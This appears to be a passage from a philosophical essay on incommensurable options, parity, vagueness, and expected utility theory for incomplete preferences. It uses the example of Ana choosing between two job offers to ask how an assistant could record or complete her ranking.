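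A defender of hard incommensurateness therefore needs a case in which it is unclear whether one option is better than another or incommensurable with it. Rabinowicz finds one in population ethics. Many people think that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse if her wellbeing falls within some neutral range. Worlds with added people at different levels within the range can't all be as good as the original, since some are better than others, so they must be incommensurable with it. Suppose the top of the range is vague and the new person's wellbeing falls in the vague region. Adding her definitely doesn't make the world worse, but it is indeterminate whether the resulting world is better than the original or incommensurable with it. This consistent description of both vagueness and hard incommensurateness is an adequate answer to Broome's charge that the two can't coexist,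 although someone who shares his doubts won't accept the description, because it assumes incommensurability.

### Vagueness without the principle

Elson rejects the collapsing principle but still thinks that incommensurability is vagueness. He argues that ordinary descriptive words are vague, and that words of praise and blame inherit their vagueness. Suppose that giving £5 a month to charity is stingy for a rich person but not for a poor one. A merchant who gives £5 and is a borderline case of being rich is then also a borderline case of being stingy. Since vagueness in evaluation exists anyway and produces pairs that pass the sweetening test, philosophers who believe in some further relation between options need to justify it. Elson adds that, to his knowledge, nobody posits such a relation outside the realm of value.

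Broome's second argument doesn't depend on the collapsing principle. Between the posts that are clearly worse than B and those that are clearly better, there seem to be degrees of closeness to being better than B. The sweetened A is ahead of B at all the weights where A is, and at some others, so in a clear sense it comes closer than A does. If A and the sweetened A were both definitely not better than B, they would have the same standing. Broome presents this as inconclusive evidence, since a believer in hard incommensurateness might find another source for these degrees.

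Elson accepts an awkward consequence of his position. If incommensurability is just indeterminacy about which relation holds, Alf and Beth are incommensurable, although everyone agrees that Beth isn't the better philosopher. This consequence seems tolerable. The more serious question is whether vagueness leaves something about hard choices unexplained, as Chang believes.

### Parity

Chang accepts the conclusion of the small-improvement argument but denies that it shows the options to be incomparable. She counts two things as comparable if some positive relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they are related and not merely how they aren't. "Better than" is a positive relation, unlike "not worse than". Someone who knew only of "better" and "worse" would call two equally good things incomparable because they had overlooked equality. Chang thinks philosophers who recognize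 only better, worse and equal have likewise overlooked a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Two options on a par are in the same neighbourhood of value, although neither is better and they aren't equal.

Her case for the new relation is the chaining argument:

1. By the small-improvement argument, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the more creative, and they aren't equally creative.
2. Imagine Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. He is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable.
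3. A long series of imaginary sculptors runs from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the one before in a single respect of creativity.
4. When two things are very different, a slight change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable if they were comparable before.
5. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.
6. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some fourth relation must.

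The argument depends mainly on step 4, which Chang applies only where the considerations can be balanced against each other. Suppose instead that nobody can weigh one person's wellbeing against another's, and one state of affairs is better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. A state in which you have 10 and I have 9 is then incomparable with one in which you have 9 and I have 10. If your wellbeing in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better than the first. A slight change makes the two states comparable here because the comparison comes from a rule that requires unanimity.

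It isn't obvious which side of this line Ana falls on. B beats A at every weight she accepts when A's work score is 5.6, but the two are unranked when it is 5.7. A tenth of a point makes the difference because her rule requires unanimity among weights, much as the other rule requires it among people. Yet Ana does balance work against family, if only roughly. Chang argues that partial orderings, which leave some pairs unranked, describe too poorly the attitudes a rational person can have. She would presumably conclude that A and B are on a par and that Ana's weights don't reflect this.

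The chaining argument looks very much like the paradox of the heap, or sorites: removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Elson argued in 2014 that it is a sorites, and that step 4 is tempting only because "comparable" is vague. Chang replies in her chapter for Andersson and Herlitz that "comparable" could hardly be vague unless "better", "worse" or "equally good" were vague too. The reply may be correct, but it doesn't rescue step 4. Talentlessi is clearly less creative than Mozart, and by step 1 Michelangelo clearly isn't, so somewhere along the series "less creative than Mozart" stops applying. One would expect that phrase to be vague, so a believer in incomparability can locate the vagueness there and explain why no single step seems to matter.

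Henrik Andersson objects that the argument begs the question. He suggests that any difference between two things can be broken down into slight differences in single respects, so anyone who accepts step 4 has already accepted that the things are comparable. Chang answers that differences between incomparable things can be broken down in the same way, and that she never claimed step 4 for all cases. She asks readers to consider for themselves whether it holds for Mozart and Michelangelo. Someone who finds the two artists incomparable has little reason to agree that step 4 holds for them.

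### Settling a case by fiat

Chang's other argument against the vagueness view deserves more weight, and it bears directly on completing a ranking. Suppose Jack has to sort people into a "bald" pile and a "not bald" pile, and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack may toss a coin, and if Jill's coin sends Herbert to the other pile, she and Jack have nothing to argue about. Suppose Jack instead has to decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. According to Chang, he can't settle this with a coin toss, and if Jill decides differently, she and Jack really disagree.

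After someone settles a hard comparison by stipulation, such as by flipping a coin, the question of how the two things compare is still open. Chang calls this "resolutional remainder." She thinks it arises even when a schoolteacher with no qmalms and nothing at stake declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's, so anxiety about important decisions doesn't explain it. She also doesn't think it helps to say that evaluative words have a special kind of vagueness that stipulation can't remove, because vagueness of that kind would no longer explain anything about hard cases.

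Elson finds the supposed disagreement between Jack and Jill incoherent. If they know all the facts and agree that neither artist is more creative, Jack can't have grounds based on creativity for putting Mozart in the "more creative" pile, because those would also be grounds for thinking Mozart more creative, which he has denied. Elson also thinks the comparison with baldness is unfair. "Bald" describes one man and depends on a few features of his hair, while "more creative than" is an evaluative comparison with many dimensions. That may be why people feel there is more to argue about with creativity.

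Chang offers a partial answer in her later chapter. She argues that a coin toss can't settle which of two careers is better because they are on a par, so a stipulation that one is better is false. This is consistent, but it explains the remainder by assuming parity, so the remainder is weaker evidence for parity than it first appeared.

Part of Chang's point holds whoever is right about parity. Ana could flip a coin to choose a job, but it would be strange for her to think the coin had shown which job was better for her. A defender of the vagueness view can agree, because choosing a sharpening gives "better for Ana" a new, precise sense. Ranking the jobs in that sense leaves it as indeterminate as before which job is better in the original sense.

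### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz accounts for parity without treating it as a basic relation. He starts from a tradition that defines value in terms of fitting attitudes. In this tradition, one thing is better than another if and only if one *ought* to prefer it, and two things are equally good if and only if one ought to be indifferent between them. Joshua Gert noticed in 2004 that using the weaker "may" alongside "ought" makes room for further relations. In Rabinowicz's version, two options are on a par if and only if one may prefer the first and may also prefer the second, though not both at once.

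Formally, he takes the set of all permissible preference orderings and defines one option as better than another if it ranks higher in every ordering in the set. Two options are on a par if each ranks above the other in some ordering. The table of Ana's rankings also illustrates this account if each column is read as an ordering that Ana may adopt, rather than as a way of sharpening a word. The sweetened A is better than A because it is above A in every column. A and B are on a par because A is above B in some columns and below it in others.

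The set can also contain orderings with gaps. There are then four possible attitudes to a pair: preferring one, preferring the other, being indifferent, and having none of these attitudes, which is a gap. At least one of the four must be permissible, and any combination might be, so there are fifteen possible relations. Parity covers four of them. In incomparability, a gap is the only permissible attitude. Rabinowicz suggests that tragic choices may be like this. For example, if a mother has to decide which of her children to save, it may be impermissible for her either to prefer one child or to be indifferent.

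This analysis allows for both vagueness and incommensurability. Suppose weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are clearly permissible for Ana, but it is unclear whether 0.39 is. If A's work score is 9.1, A beats B at every weight from 0.4 up but loses at 0.39, so it is indeterminate whether A is better than B or on a par with it. With its original score of 8, A is definitely on a par with B, whether or not 0.39 is permissible. One can also reply to Broome's point about degrees by asking how many of the permissible orderings put A first. Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz later use the set of orderings in this way to define how close one item comes to being better than another.

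### Consequences for completing a ranking

The vagueness view, Chang's parity and Rabinowicz's analysis can all start from Ana's range of weights, and all three allow her to take either job. They differ on what an assistant would be doing if it stored 0.5 as her weight.

If "better for Ana" is vague, a weight of 0.5 is one admissible sharpening among many. It is consistent with everything definitely true of the posts, but nothing makes it preferable to 0.42. The assistant should not tell Ana that A is better for her, because that remains indeterminate. Recording that neither post is better and that they aren't equal would be a worse mistake, since that is false at every weight. An accurate record would give the range of admissible weights. The assistant already had a reason to keep to one weight, which was to avoid waste. Vagueness adds another, because someone who judges one pair by 0.42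 and the next by 0.5 has changed the meaning of "better" between them.

If the posts are on a par, it is wrong to rank either one as better or to call them equal. Leaving the pair blank is better than storing 0.5, but by Chang's standards it is still inaccurate, because a blank doesn't distinguish parity from incomparability. The difference matters to her because she thinks that only comparable options allow a justified choice, and that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing to it.

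Rabinowicz's analysis gives the most permissive answer. Ana may adopt the ordering that goes with 0.5 or the one that goes with 0.42, and if gaps are also permissible, she may adopt neither. A completion can therefore be permissible without being the correct one. Completion is ruled out only in a case like the mother's, where a gap is the sole permissible attitude.

This permission is narrower than it seems, because Rabinowicz understands a preference as a disposition to choose. If a preference were a judgment that one option is better, Ana could not properly prefer A while knowing that it was on a par with B. With 0.5 she has a permissible policy for choosing jobs, but she would still be wrong to conclude that A is better. The permission also belongs only to Ana, so she may come to prefer A, but an assistant has no grounds for recording that she already does.

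## Expected utility theory without complete preferences

An assistant that stored Ana's whole range of weights would have an accurate record of how she ranks posts. But most real decisions also involve risk. An offer may fall through, or her mother may recover. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers risky options only for agents with complete preferences, so a record with gaps would be of limited use without a comparable theory for agents like Ana. Economists have built one that drops completeness and keeps the other axioms almost unchanged. It has surprising consequences for some lotteries, and philosophers disagree about whether the problem lies in the theory, the gaps in preferences, or neither.

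From here on, suppose that at each weight Ana values a lottery at its expected score. A fair coin toss between A and B is then worth 4.6 (the average of 4.4 and 4.8) when the weight on work is 0.4, and 4.9 when it is 0.6.

### Aumann's single function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw in 1944 that a theory without completeness was possible. They expected it to involve "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility" but did not develop it. In 1962, Robert Aumann dropped completeness, kept transitivity and independence, and used a weak form of continuity. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) state this continuity condition in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. It requires that if an agent prefers every lottery between X and Y to Z, so long as the lottery gives X some chance, then she does not prefer Z to Y.

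Aumann showed that if there are finitely many outcomes, such an agent has at least one utility function with these two properties:

- If she strictly prefers one lottery to another, it has the higher expected utility.
- If she is indifferent between two lotteries, they have the same expected utility.

Under both conditions, preferences constrain the numbers, but the numbers don't determine the preferences. Ana's score at a weight of 0.5 is a function of this kind. It gives A 5.0 and B 4.5, although she leaves them unranked. It also gives 4.5 to a post with 7 for work and 2 for family, and she certainly prefers A to that post, which is worse for work and no better for family. Someone who had only the function therefore couldn't tell whether a pair of scores like 5.0 and 4.5 reflected a preference or a gap in her preferences.

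If an assistant maximizes expected utility using a function of this kind, such as Ana's score at 0.5, it will never accept a post when she strictly prefers another available one. However, it will return only A when she would have considered both A and B.

### A set of functions

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, recover the lost information by using many functions at once. Their theorem has the following conditions:

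- *Outcomes*: the possible outcomes form a compact space. Any finite list of posts does, and so does the full range of posts with scores from 0 to 10.
- *Preference*: the agent weakly prefers every lottery to itself, and her weak preferences are transitive.
- *Independence*: the von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom, applied to weak preferences.
- *Continuity*: if she weakly prefers each lottery in one sequence to the matching lottery in another, and both sequences converge, she weakly prefers the first limit to the second.

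Given such a space of outcomes, her preferences satisfy independence and continuity if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

An agent considers X at least as good as Y if and only if X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's for every utility function u in the set U.

This is the unanimity rule Ana has been using, with her score at each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as the set U. The 2002 version of the paper points out that groups have the same structure. If each member of a coalition has a utility function, and the coalition prefers one option to another only when it is better for some members and worse for none, the coalition's preferences will usually be incomplete even though each member's are complete.

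The theorem's limits don't affect someone choosing between jobs. With finitely many outcomes, a weaker continuity condition is enough. Dubra and his co-authors left open whether it is enough in general, and McCarthy and colleagues showed that it isn't. Whenever the number of outcomes is infinite, some preferences satisfy independence and the weaker condition even though no set of expected utilities represents them, but such preferences have to be very complicated.

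Choosing a zero and unit makes a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function unique. A set of utility functions is unique in a looser sense. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when the same functions can be built from both by multiplying functions by positive numbers, adding them together, adding constants and taking limits.

For Ana, this result fixes the range of weights at 0.4 to 0.6. Combining her scores at those two weights in any positive proportions gives a multiple of her score at some weight between them, never outside them, so a set that ran from 0.35 to 0.6 would represent different preferences. But the result doesn't determine which functions within the range belong to the set. Her total score changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so a lottery that is ahead at both ends is ahead everywhere between them. The two end functions alone therefore represent her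 preferences as well as the whole range does, and so do the two ends together with the functions for 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43.

Counting functions would therefore be a mistake. Half the functions favour A over B in the set with only the two ends, but only one does in the set with five, even though Ana's preferences are the same in both cases. The 78% chance that A is better, from the epistemic view, relied on the extra assumption that every weight in the range was equally likely.

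### Many completions and no favourite

Every weight in Ana's range gives a completion of her preferences except the two ends, 0.4 and 0.6, which turn some of her strict preferences into ties. If A's work score is 9, for example, Ana strictly prefers A to B, but the two score equally at 0.4. Gorno (2017) proves in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* that, under the conditions of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, some set of utility functions represents the same preferences and contains only functions that keep all the strict ones. For Ana, the weights strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 give such a set, and their completions are the only ones that satisfy the expected utility axioms.

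Ana's preferences give no reason to choose one of these completions over another, since each keeps all of her preferences. Combining the functions doesn't help either, because which job comes first depends on the units chosen for each function. Adding her scores at 0.4 and 0.6 gives twice her score at 0.5, which puts A first. Multiplying the score at 0.4 by four doesn't change which lotteries that function ranks higher, so the set still represents the same preferences. But the new sum is five times her score at 0.44, which puts B first by 4.68 to 4.64.

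Dubra and his co-authors' proof, which extends Aumann's result to infinitely many outcomes, involves the same arbitrariness. They list functions from the set, give each one half the weight of the one before, and add them up. The sum keeps every strict preference whatever the order of the list, but the completion generally changes if the functions that favour family move from the start of the list to the end. This doesn't matter for proving that a completion exists, but it means that any rule an assistant uses to select one has to draw on something besides the preferences being completed.

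### Continuity and completeness

The theory does give something up. Continuity axioms look like technicalities, but some of them are jointly strong enough to rule out gaps. In 1971 the economist David Schmeidler proved a theorem of this kind for preferences over any connected space of options. Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, proved one for lotteries over finitely many prizes. He assumes transitivity, independence and at least one strict preference, and considers three further conditions:

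- *Herstein-Milnor continuity*: for any lotteries X, Y and Z, the set of probabilities at which a mixture of X and Y is at least as good as Z includes its end points.
- *The Archimedean axiom*: if the agent prefers X to Y, she still prefers X to Y when X carries some sufficiently small chance of turning into Z instead, whatever Z is.
- *Completeness*.

Any two of these imply the third. An agent with gaps can satisfy either continuity condition, but not both.

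Ana's posts show why. Take the dreadful post that scores 0 on both values, which she ranks below A and below B. Consider a lottery that gives A with some probability and the dreadful post otherwise, and let the probability of A rise from zero. At first Ana strictly prefers both A and B to the lottery. At 100% she can't, because the lottery is simply A. So there is a boundary probability at which she stops strictly preferring both. If her preferences satisfied the Herstein-Milnor condition, both posts would still be at least as good as the lottery at the boundary. If they also satisfied the Archimedean axiom, she couldn't strictly prefer both posts there, because she would then still prefer both at a slightly higher probability of A. She would therefore have to be indifferent between the lottery and one of the posts. If that post is B, then A is at least as good as the lottery, which is exactly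 as good as B, so A is at least as good as B. If it is A, then B is at least as good as A by the same reasoning. Either way, A and B would be comparable.

The boundary is actually at 75%. A 75% chance of A is worth 3.3 at a weight of 0.4 and 4.2 at a weight of 0.6, compared with 4.8 and 4.2 for B. Ana strictly prefers B, because it is ahead at one end of the range and level at the other. If the chance of A rises by one in a million, the lottery moves ahead at 0.6, and she can no longer rank the two. This violates the Archimedean axiom, which requires a strict preference to survive small enough changes in probability. She could instead count one option as strictly better only if it is ahead at *every* weight. That would satisfy the Archimedean axiom but violate the other condition, because B would be better than the lottery at every probability below 75% but not even at least as good at exactly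 75%.

As the probability rises, Ben goes from preferring B to preferring the lottery, and he is indifferent at the boundary. If someone's preferences have a gap, the boundary lies between preferring one option and not ranking the two, so it has to be assigned to one side or the other. Ben's indifference spares him this choice.

Giving up the Archimedean axiom seems a small loss here. People usually reject it because they think that one thing matters infinitely more than another, so that no chance of losing it is worth taking. But all of Ana's weights are ordinary numbers, and her preferences lack a margin only at exact boundaries that no real choice would reveal. Anyone who wanted to derive completeness from continuity would have to explain why a rational person must both have a margin for every strict preference and keep every weak preference in the limit. Mathematical convenience doesn't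 explain this. The theorems do show, however, that a defender of gaps can't drop completeness and leave everything else exactly as it was.

### Opaque sweetening

The set of functions also ranks some lotteries whose prizes Ana can't rank. The philosopher Caspar Hare discussed the best-known case in his 2010 paper *Take the Sugar*. Let A+ be the sweetened A, with a work score of 8.5, and B+ the improved B, with a family score of 6.5. A fair coin decides the prize in each of two lotteries.

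| | Heads | Tails | Expected score at weight 0.4 | Expected score at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ | 4.85 | 5.15 |

The sweetened lottery scores 0.25 higher at every weight, so Ana should prefer it if the theory is right. But if the coin lands heads, the plain lottery gives her A and the sweetened one gives her B+, and if it lands tails, they give her B and A+ respectively. She leaves both pairs unranked, so however the coin lands, she won't prefer what the sweetened lottery gives her to what the plain one would have given her. The sweetening is called "opaque" because she doesn't know which post it will go to.

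Two principles conflict here. According to *Stochastic Dominance*, Ana should prefer one lottery to another if she can pair each prize in the first with an equally likely prize in the second, so that every prize in the first is at least as good as its partner and at least one is better. She can do this by pairing A+ with A and B+ with B. According to *Statewise Maximality*, she may decline to prefer a lottery if she doesn't prefer its prize in any state of the world. Miriam Schoenfield defended a principle like this in 2014, as did Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield.

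The theory of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok can't be neutral evidence in this dispute because it describes a lottery only by the probabilities of its prizes. "A on heads, B on tails" and "B on heads, A on tails" are therefore the same lottery by assumption. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue for Stochastic Dominance without this assumption.

Francis and Gustafsson first answer an argument for Statewise Maximality, which is that Ana may defer to a better-informed version of herself with the same tastes. Once that Ana has seen the coin, she will have no preference for the sweetened prize, so the present Ana needn't have one either. They reply that the same reasoning gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose one lottery gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. Ana knows that after the toss she will prefer one lottery's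 prize to the other's, but she should obviously be indifferent between the lotteries now. Or suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. The informed Ana will certainly wish that she had placed one of the bets, yet not betting may be the only sensible choice. A defender of Statewise Maximality has to explain why Ana may defer to her informed self's lack of a preference but not to these other attitudes.

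Another argument, which Schoenfield makes in terms of value, is that preferences between lotteries should serve preferences between final outcomes. If the sweetened lottery won't bring Ana an outcome she prefers, why prefer the lottery? One way to make this precise is to treat a state as neutral whenever she leaves its prizes unranked, and let the remaining states decide. That leads to disaster with three equally likely states:

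| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Lottery 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Lottery 3 | B | A | A+ |

Lottery 1 beats lottery 2 in the first state, and the other two states are neutral. In the same way, lottery 2 beats lottery 3 in the second state, and lottery 3 beats lottery 1 in the third. Ana would have circular preferences among three lotteries that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

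Francis and Gustafsson think that preferences between lotteries should instead depend on whatever makes the outcomes worth having. Ana cares about work and family. The sweetened lottery has an expected work score of 5.75, compared with 5.5 for the plain one, and an expected family score of 4.25, compared with 4. She can see that it is better in both respects, even though she can't say whether A or B+ is better overall.

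Their positive argument is meant to persuade someone who still thinks that the side of the coin might matter. It relies on transitivity and on the Sure-Thing Principle, a relative of independence, by which Ana should ignore any state in which two lotteries give the same prize. It also assumes that the side of the coin doesn't matter when one prize is at least as good as the other on every value. Let D be the dreadful post. Ana should then be indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and the reverse, and the same goes for B and D. Now take three equally likely states again:

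| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A | B | D |
| Lottery 2 | D | B | A |
| Lottery 3 | B | D | A |
| Lottery 4 | B | A | D |

Ana is indifferent between lotteries 1 and 2 because they agree in state 2 and otherwise only swap A and D. The same reasoning applies to lotteries 2 and 3, which agree in state 3 and swap B and D, and to lotteries 3 and 4, which agree in state 1 and swap A and D. By transitivity, she is indifferent between lotteries 1 and 4. Both give D in state 3, so she can ignore that state, which leaves her indifferent between "A on heads, B on tails" and "B on heads, A on tails". She prefers the sweetened lottery to the second of these because it gives a better prize on both sides of the coin, so she also prefers it to the first, which is the plain lottery.

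Someone could still reject the Sure-Thing Principle, but rejecting Stochastic Dominance is unattractive even without this proof. If Ana had no preference between the sweetened and plain lotteries, she would still have to prefer the sweetened lottery to the plain one with heads and tails swapped. She would be treating the label on a fair coin as if it mattered to her career. I think the case for Stochastic Dominance is stronger. Under that principle, Ana can lack a preference between two posts and still prefer some lotteries over others that include the same posts. An assistant that has no view about A and B can therefore still choose the sweetened lottery for her.

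### A coin toss that beats a sure thing

A third post, C, makes the case harder. It scores 4.5 for both work and family, so its overall score is 4.5 at every weight. Ana does not rank C against A, which scores 4.4 at one end of her range and 5.6 at the other, or against B, which scores 4.8 at the first end and 4.2 at the second. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 4.6 at the first end and 4.9 at the second. By the unanimity rule, she therefore prefers the coin toss to C, although she prefers neither A nor B to C.

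Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, finds such preferences implausible. Under his principle of Negative Dominance, someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. He remarks that a person takes home only the outcome of a lottery. If Ana tosses the coin, she will get A or B, and she wouldn't have given up C for either.

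Negative Dominance is weaker than Statewise Maximality and allows Ana to prefer the sweetened lottery to the plain one, because the sweetened lottery can yield A+, which she prefers to A, an outcome of the plain lottery. Lederman himself accepts Stochastic Dominance, and he points out that every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies Negative Dominance. If someone with complete preferences, like Ben, prefers no outcome of one lottery to any outcome of another, he finds every outcome of the second at least as good as every outcome of the first, and no sensible person would then prefer the first lottery.

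Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete in this way. A version of the conflict appears if Ana has two more possible posts: P, with 8 for work and 6 for family, and Q, with 3 for work and 2 for family.

1. P is better than Q on both values, so a coin toss between them involves no gap. Since Ana is neutral about risk, she is indifferent between this coin toss and a sure post with the average scores, 5.5 for work and 4 for family. Call that post M.
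2. Now take a lottery with an equal chance of A, B, P and Q. A and P both score 8 for work, so a toss between them is as good as a post with 8 for work and 4 for family. B and Q both score 3 for work, so a toss between them is as good as a post with 3 and 4. A toss between those two posts is as good as M. By independence, the four-way lottery is as good as M too.
3. The four-way lottery is also a coin toss between two smaller lotteries, "A or B" and "P or Q". The second is as good as M by step 1. If the whole is as good as M, then by independence "A or B" must be as good as M as well.
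4. M scores 4.6 at a weight of 0.4 and 4.9 at 0.6, so Ana prefers it to C. She must therefore prefer a coin toss between A and B to C, which violates Negative Dominance.

Lederman's own proofs rely on weaker assumptions. In his main example, a shopper has no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges, and the proof averages only lotteries whose outcomes differ in one kind of fruit. He then shows that the conflict remains if the shopper is averse to risk within each kind, or if each extra apple matters less to her than the one before.

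Ana leaves both A and B unranked against C, but she ranks M, which lies exactly halfway between A and B, against C. One way to avoid the conflict would be to deny that this can happen and require that anything between two posts unranked against C also be unranked against C. Lederman thinks this requirement is too strong. Someone who can't rank a gain for work against a loss for family should also be able to leave the opposite trade unranked, and a large enough gain on one value will usually outweigh a small loss on the other. If so, posts like M are hard to avoid.

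### Which principle to give up

Lederman keeps gaps and Negative Dominance and gives up independence. He thinks averaging discards information about which scores occur together. "A or B" and "P or Q" have the same average scores, but the first pairs good work with bad family life, while the second pairs good work with good family life. In his theory, averages apply only to lotteries whose outcomes the person can all rank against each other. "P or Q" is therefore as good as M, but "A or B" need not be, so step 3 fails. He proves that this rule is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and Negative Dominance, at least for someone who leaves every exchange between two values unranked.

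The theory is less developed than the one it would replace. Lederman has found no simple formula that represents such preferences, and no single idea that explains why the principles belong together. Independence also fails in an unfamiliar way. In Lederman's theory, the shopper may be indifferent between doing nothing and a fair bet in apples, and between doing nothing and a fair bet in oranges, yet not be indifferent between doing nothing and a coin toss that decides which bet she makes. People who reject independence usually do so because mixing lotteries can remove a guaranteed minimum, as when a sure million becomes only a chance of a million, but the failures in Lederman's theory don't involve losing a guarantee.

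Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance, which they say reflects an "overall-ranking fetish". They compare a job offering $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday with a coin toss between a job offering $100,000 and 55 days and one offering $200,000 and 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the certain job beats its average on both pay and holiday. Someone who values each in proportion to its amount would presumably prefer the certain job to the toss, and might do so even if she couldn't rank it against either of the other jobs.

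C differs slightly from the plain offer in this example. The coin toss between A and B is better than C for work, 5.5 to 4.5, but worse for family, 4 to 4.5, so Ana needs her weights to see that the toss is better overall. A post with 5.4 for work and 3.9 for family would match the example more closely. She leaves that post unranked against both A and B, and the coin toss beats it on both values. Negative Dominance would still forbid her to prefer the toss, which is hard to accept because the toss is better in everything she cares about.

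The dispute about vagueness also makes the result look less strange. A beats C at every weight above about 0.42, and B beats C at every weight below 0.5, so at least one of them is better than C at every weight Ana accepts. If her weights are ways of making "better for Ana" precise, it is true that A or B is better than C, but indeterminate which. She can prefer the toss for the same reason that someone might back a pair of runners against a third without knowing which of the pair is faster. The toss also hedges, since at a weight of 0.4 she risks losing 0.1 for a chance of gaining 0.3, and at 0.6 she risks losing 0.3 for a chance of gaining 1.1.

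Someone who believes in parity or hard incommensurateness can't say this, because in that view A is definitely not better than C, and neither is B. They can justify preferring the toss only by the respect-by-respect reasoning that Francis and Gustafsson recommend. If they find that reasoning unconvincing, their view has a real problem.

Lederman acknowledges that some readers will take his results as evidence against incomplete preferences. The results give completeness an advantage, because Ben can satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance and Ana can't. But they refute gaps only for someone who is more confident in both principles than in the gaps. Everyone else can drop one of the principles, and Negative Dominance is the better one to drop. It is appealing mainly because, when preferences are complete, not preferring an outcome means finding the alternative at least as good, and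 that inference fails when there are gaps.

The choice of principle can change what an assistant recommends. Suppose Ana has all three offers. She prefers neither A nor B to C, so a rule that permits any undominated post allows her to take C, even though no weight in her range ranks C first. If she can also toss a coin between A and B, and her preferences satisfy independence, she prefers the toss to C, so C is dominated. An assistant that uses the whole set of utility functions can then advise her against C, since every completion ranks A or B above it, without taking a view on whether she should go abroad.

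## Whether reflection finds a ranking or makes one

A set of utility functions can record the weights Ana accepts today. An assistant that serves her idealized values also has to estimate which weights she would accept after learning more and thinking for longer. If her range would narrow until the same post ranked first at every remaining weight, the assistant could fill the gap in her ranking now and spare her that work. If the range would stay wide, or would narrow only because she made up her mind, she does not yet have a ranking for the assistant to find.

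### Tentative and assertive gaps

In the 1990s the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two kinds of incompleteness. Incompleteness is *tentative* when a person hasn't ranked two options yet but might with more information or thought. It is *assertive* when she has considered them and judges that they can't be ranked.

Suppose Ana has had the offers for two days, and her range of 0.4 to 0.6 is a rough first answer. After a month it might shrink to between 0.46 and 0.5, which is entirely above 4/9, and she would then prefer A. It might shrink to between 0.41 and 0.43, and she would prefer B. Or it might shrink to between 0.42 and 0.52, and she would know her own mind better but still be unable to rank the posts. Suppose instead that after the month her range is still 0.4 to 0.6, and she thinks any more exact figure would misstate how much her work and her mother matter to her. Her incompleteness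 has then become assertive. An assistant that stored 0.5 on the second day would be guessing at an answer she hadn't given, while one that stored it after the month would be contradicting her.

Ana could insist that the posts are unrankable and still be mistaken, since she might realize in the spring that she had wanted A all along. Sen's distinction is about how a person regards the gap in her own preferences, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's distinction between resolvable and irresolvable incompleteness is about what further thought would produce. Like her other judgments, Ana's claim that the posts are unrankable belongs to her idealized values only if it would survive the correction of her mistakes.

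Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that the standard for how sure a person needs to be about how two options compare is practical certainty, which depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. Someone who is fairly sure that she switched off the kitchen lights needn't go back to check, but someone who wonders whether she left a baby in a parked car has to be much surer. In the same way, a person can be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equally good.

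A career is important, so an assistant has some reason to question Ana's report that she can't rank the posts. If it wrongly treats the matter as open, it asks her an unnecessary question, but if it wrongly treats the matter as settled, it may turn down an offer she would have wanted.

### The fully informed self

In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which makes milk hard to digest. A Lonnie who knew everything about his body would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Views of this kind are called full-information accounts.

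Railton requires the information to be vivid as well as complete. Learning about six weeks of leave changed a score but not Ana's range of weights, whereas vivid knowledge might make that range much narrower. A fully informed Ana would know what it is like to take a call from her mother's hospital when she is a long flight away, and what it is like to begin a tenth year in the duller post. Full information could therefore close gaps that facts about contracts can't.

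In the mid-1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati, working separately, questioned whether such an adviser would have a single standpoint from which to compare the lives. Sobel argued that she would need to know each life from the inside, and that knowing some lives this way requires not knowing others. Part of what it is like to live an Amish life, for instance, may come from never having known the alternatives, so someone who tries it after twenty years in a city may not learn what it is like for the Amish. Sobel considered letting the adviser live the lives one after another, but then the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. He also considered erasing her memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but he saw little reason to trust the judgment of someone who had just regained several lifetimes of memories at once.

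Suppose that living through A and then B would leave Ana with a weight of 0.42, while the reverse order would leave her with 0.5. She would have the same information either way, but she would rank B above A after one order and A above B after the other. Full information doesn't specify which order to use.

Rosati objects that people take in information through their own traits, and that appreciating different lives requires different traits. The adviser may need ambition and a liking for solitude to appreciate the post abroad as someone who thrives there would, but she may need attachments that make solitude look bleak to appreciate the post near Ana's mother. With only one set of traits, she would misjudge one of the lives. But if she were changed enough to appreciate every life, she might be so unlike Ana that Ana could reasonably ask why this person's opinion should count as her own.

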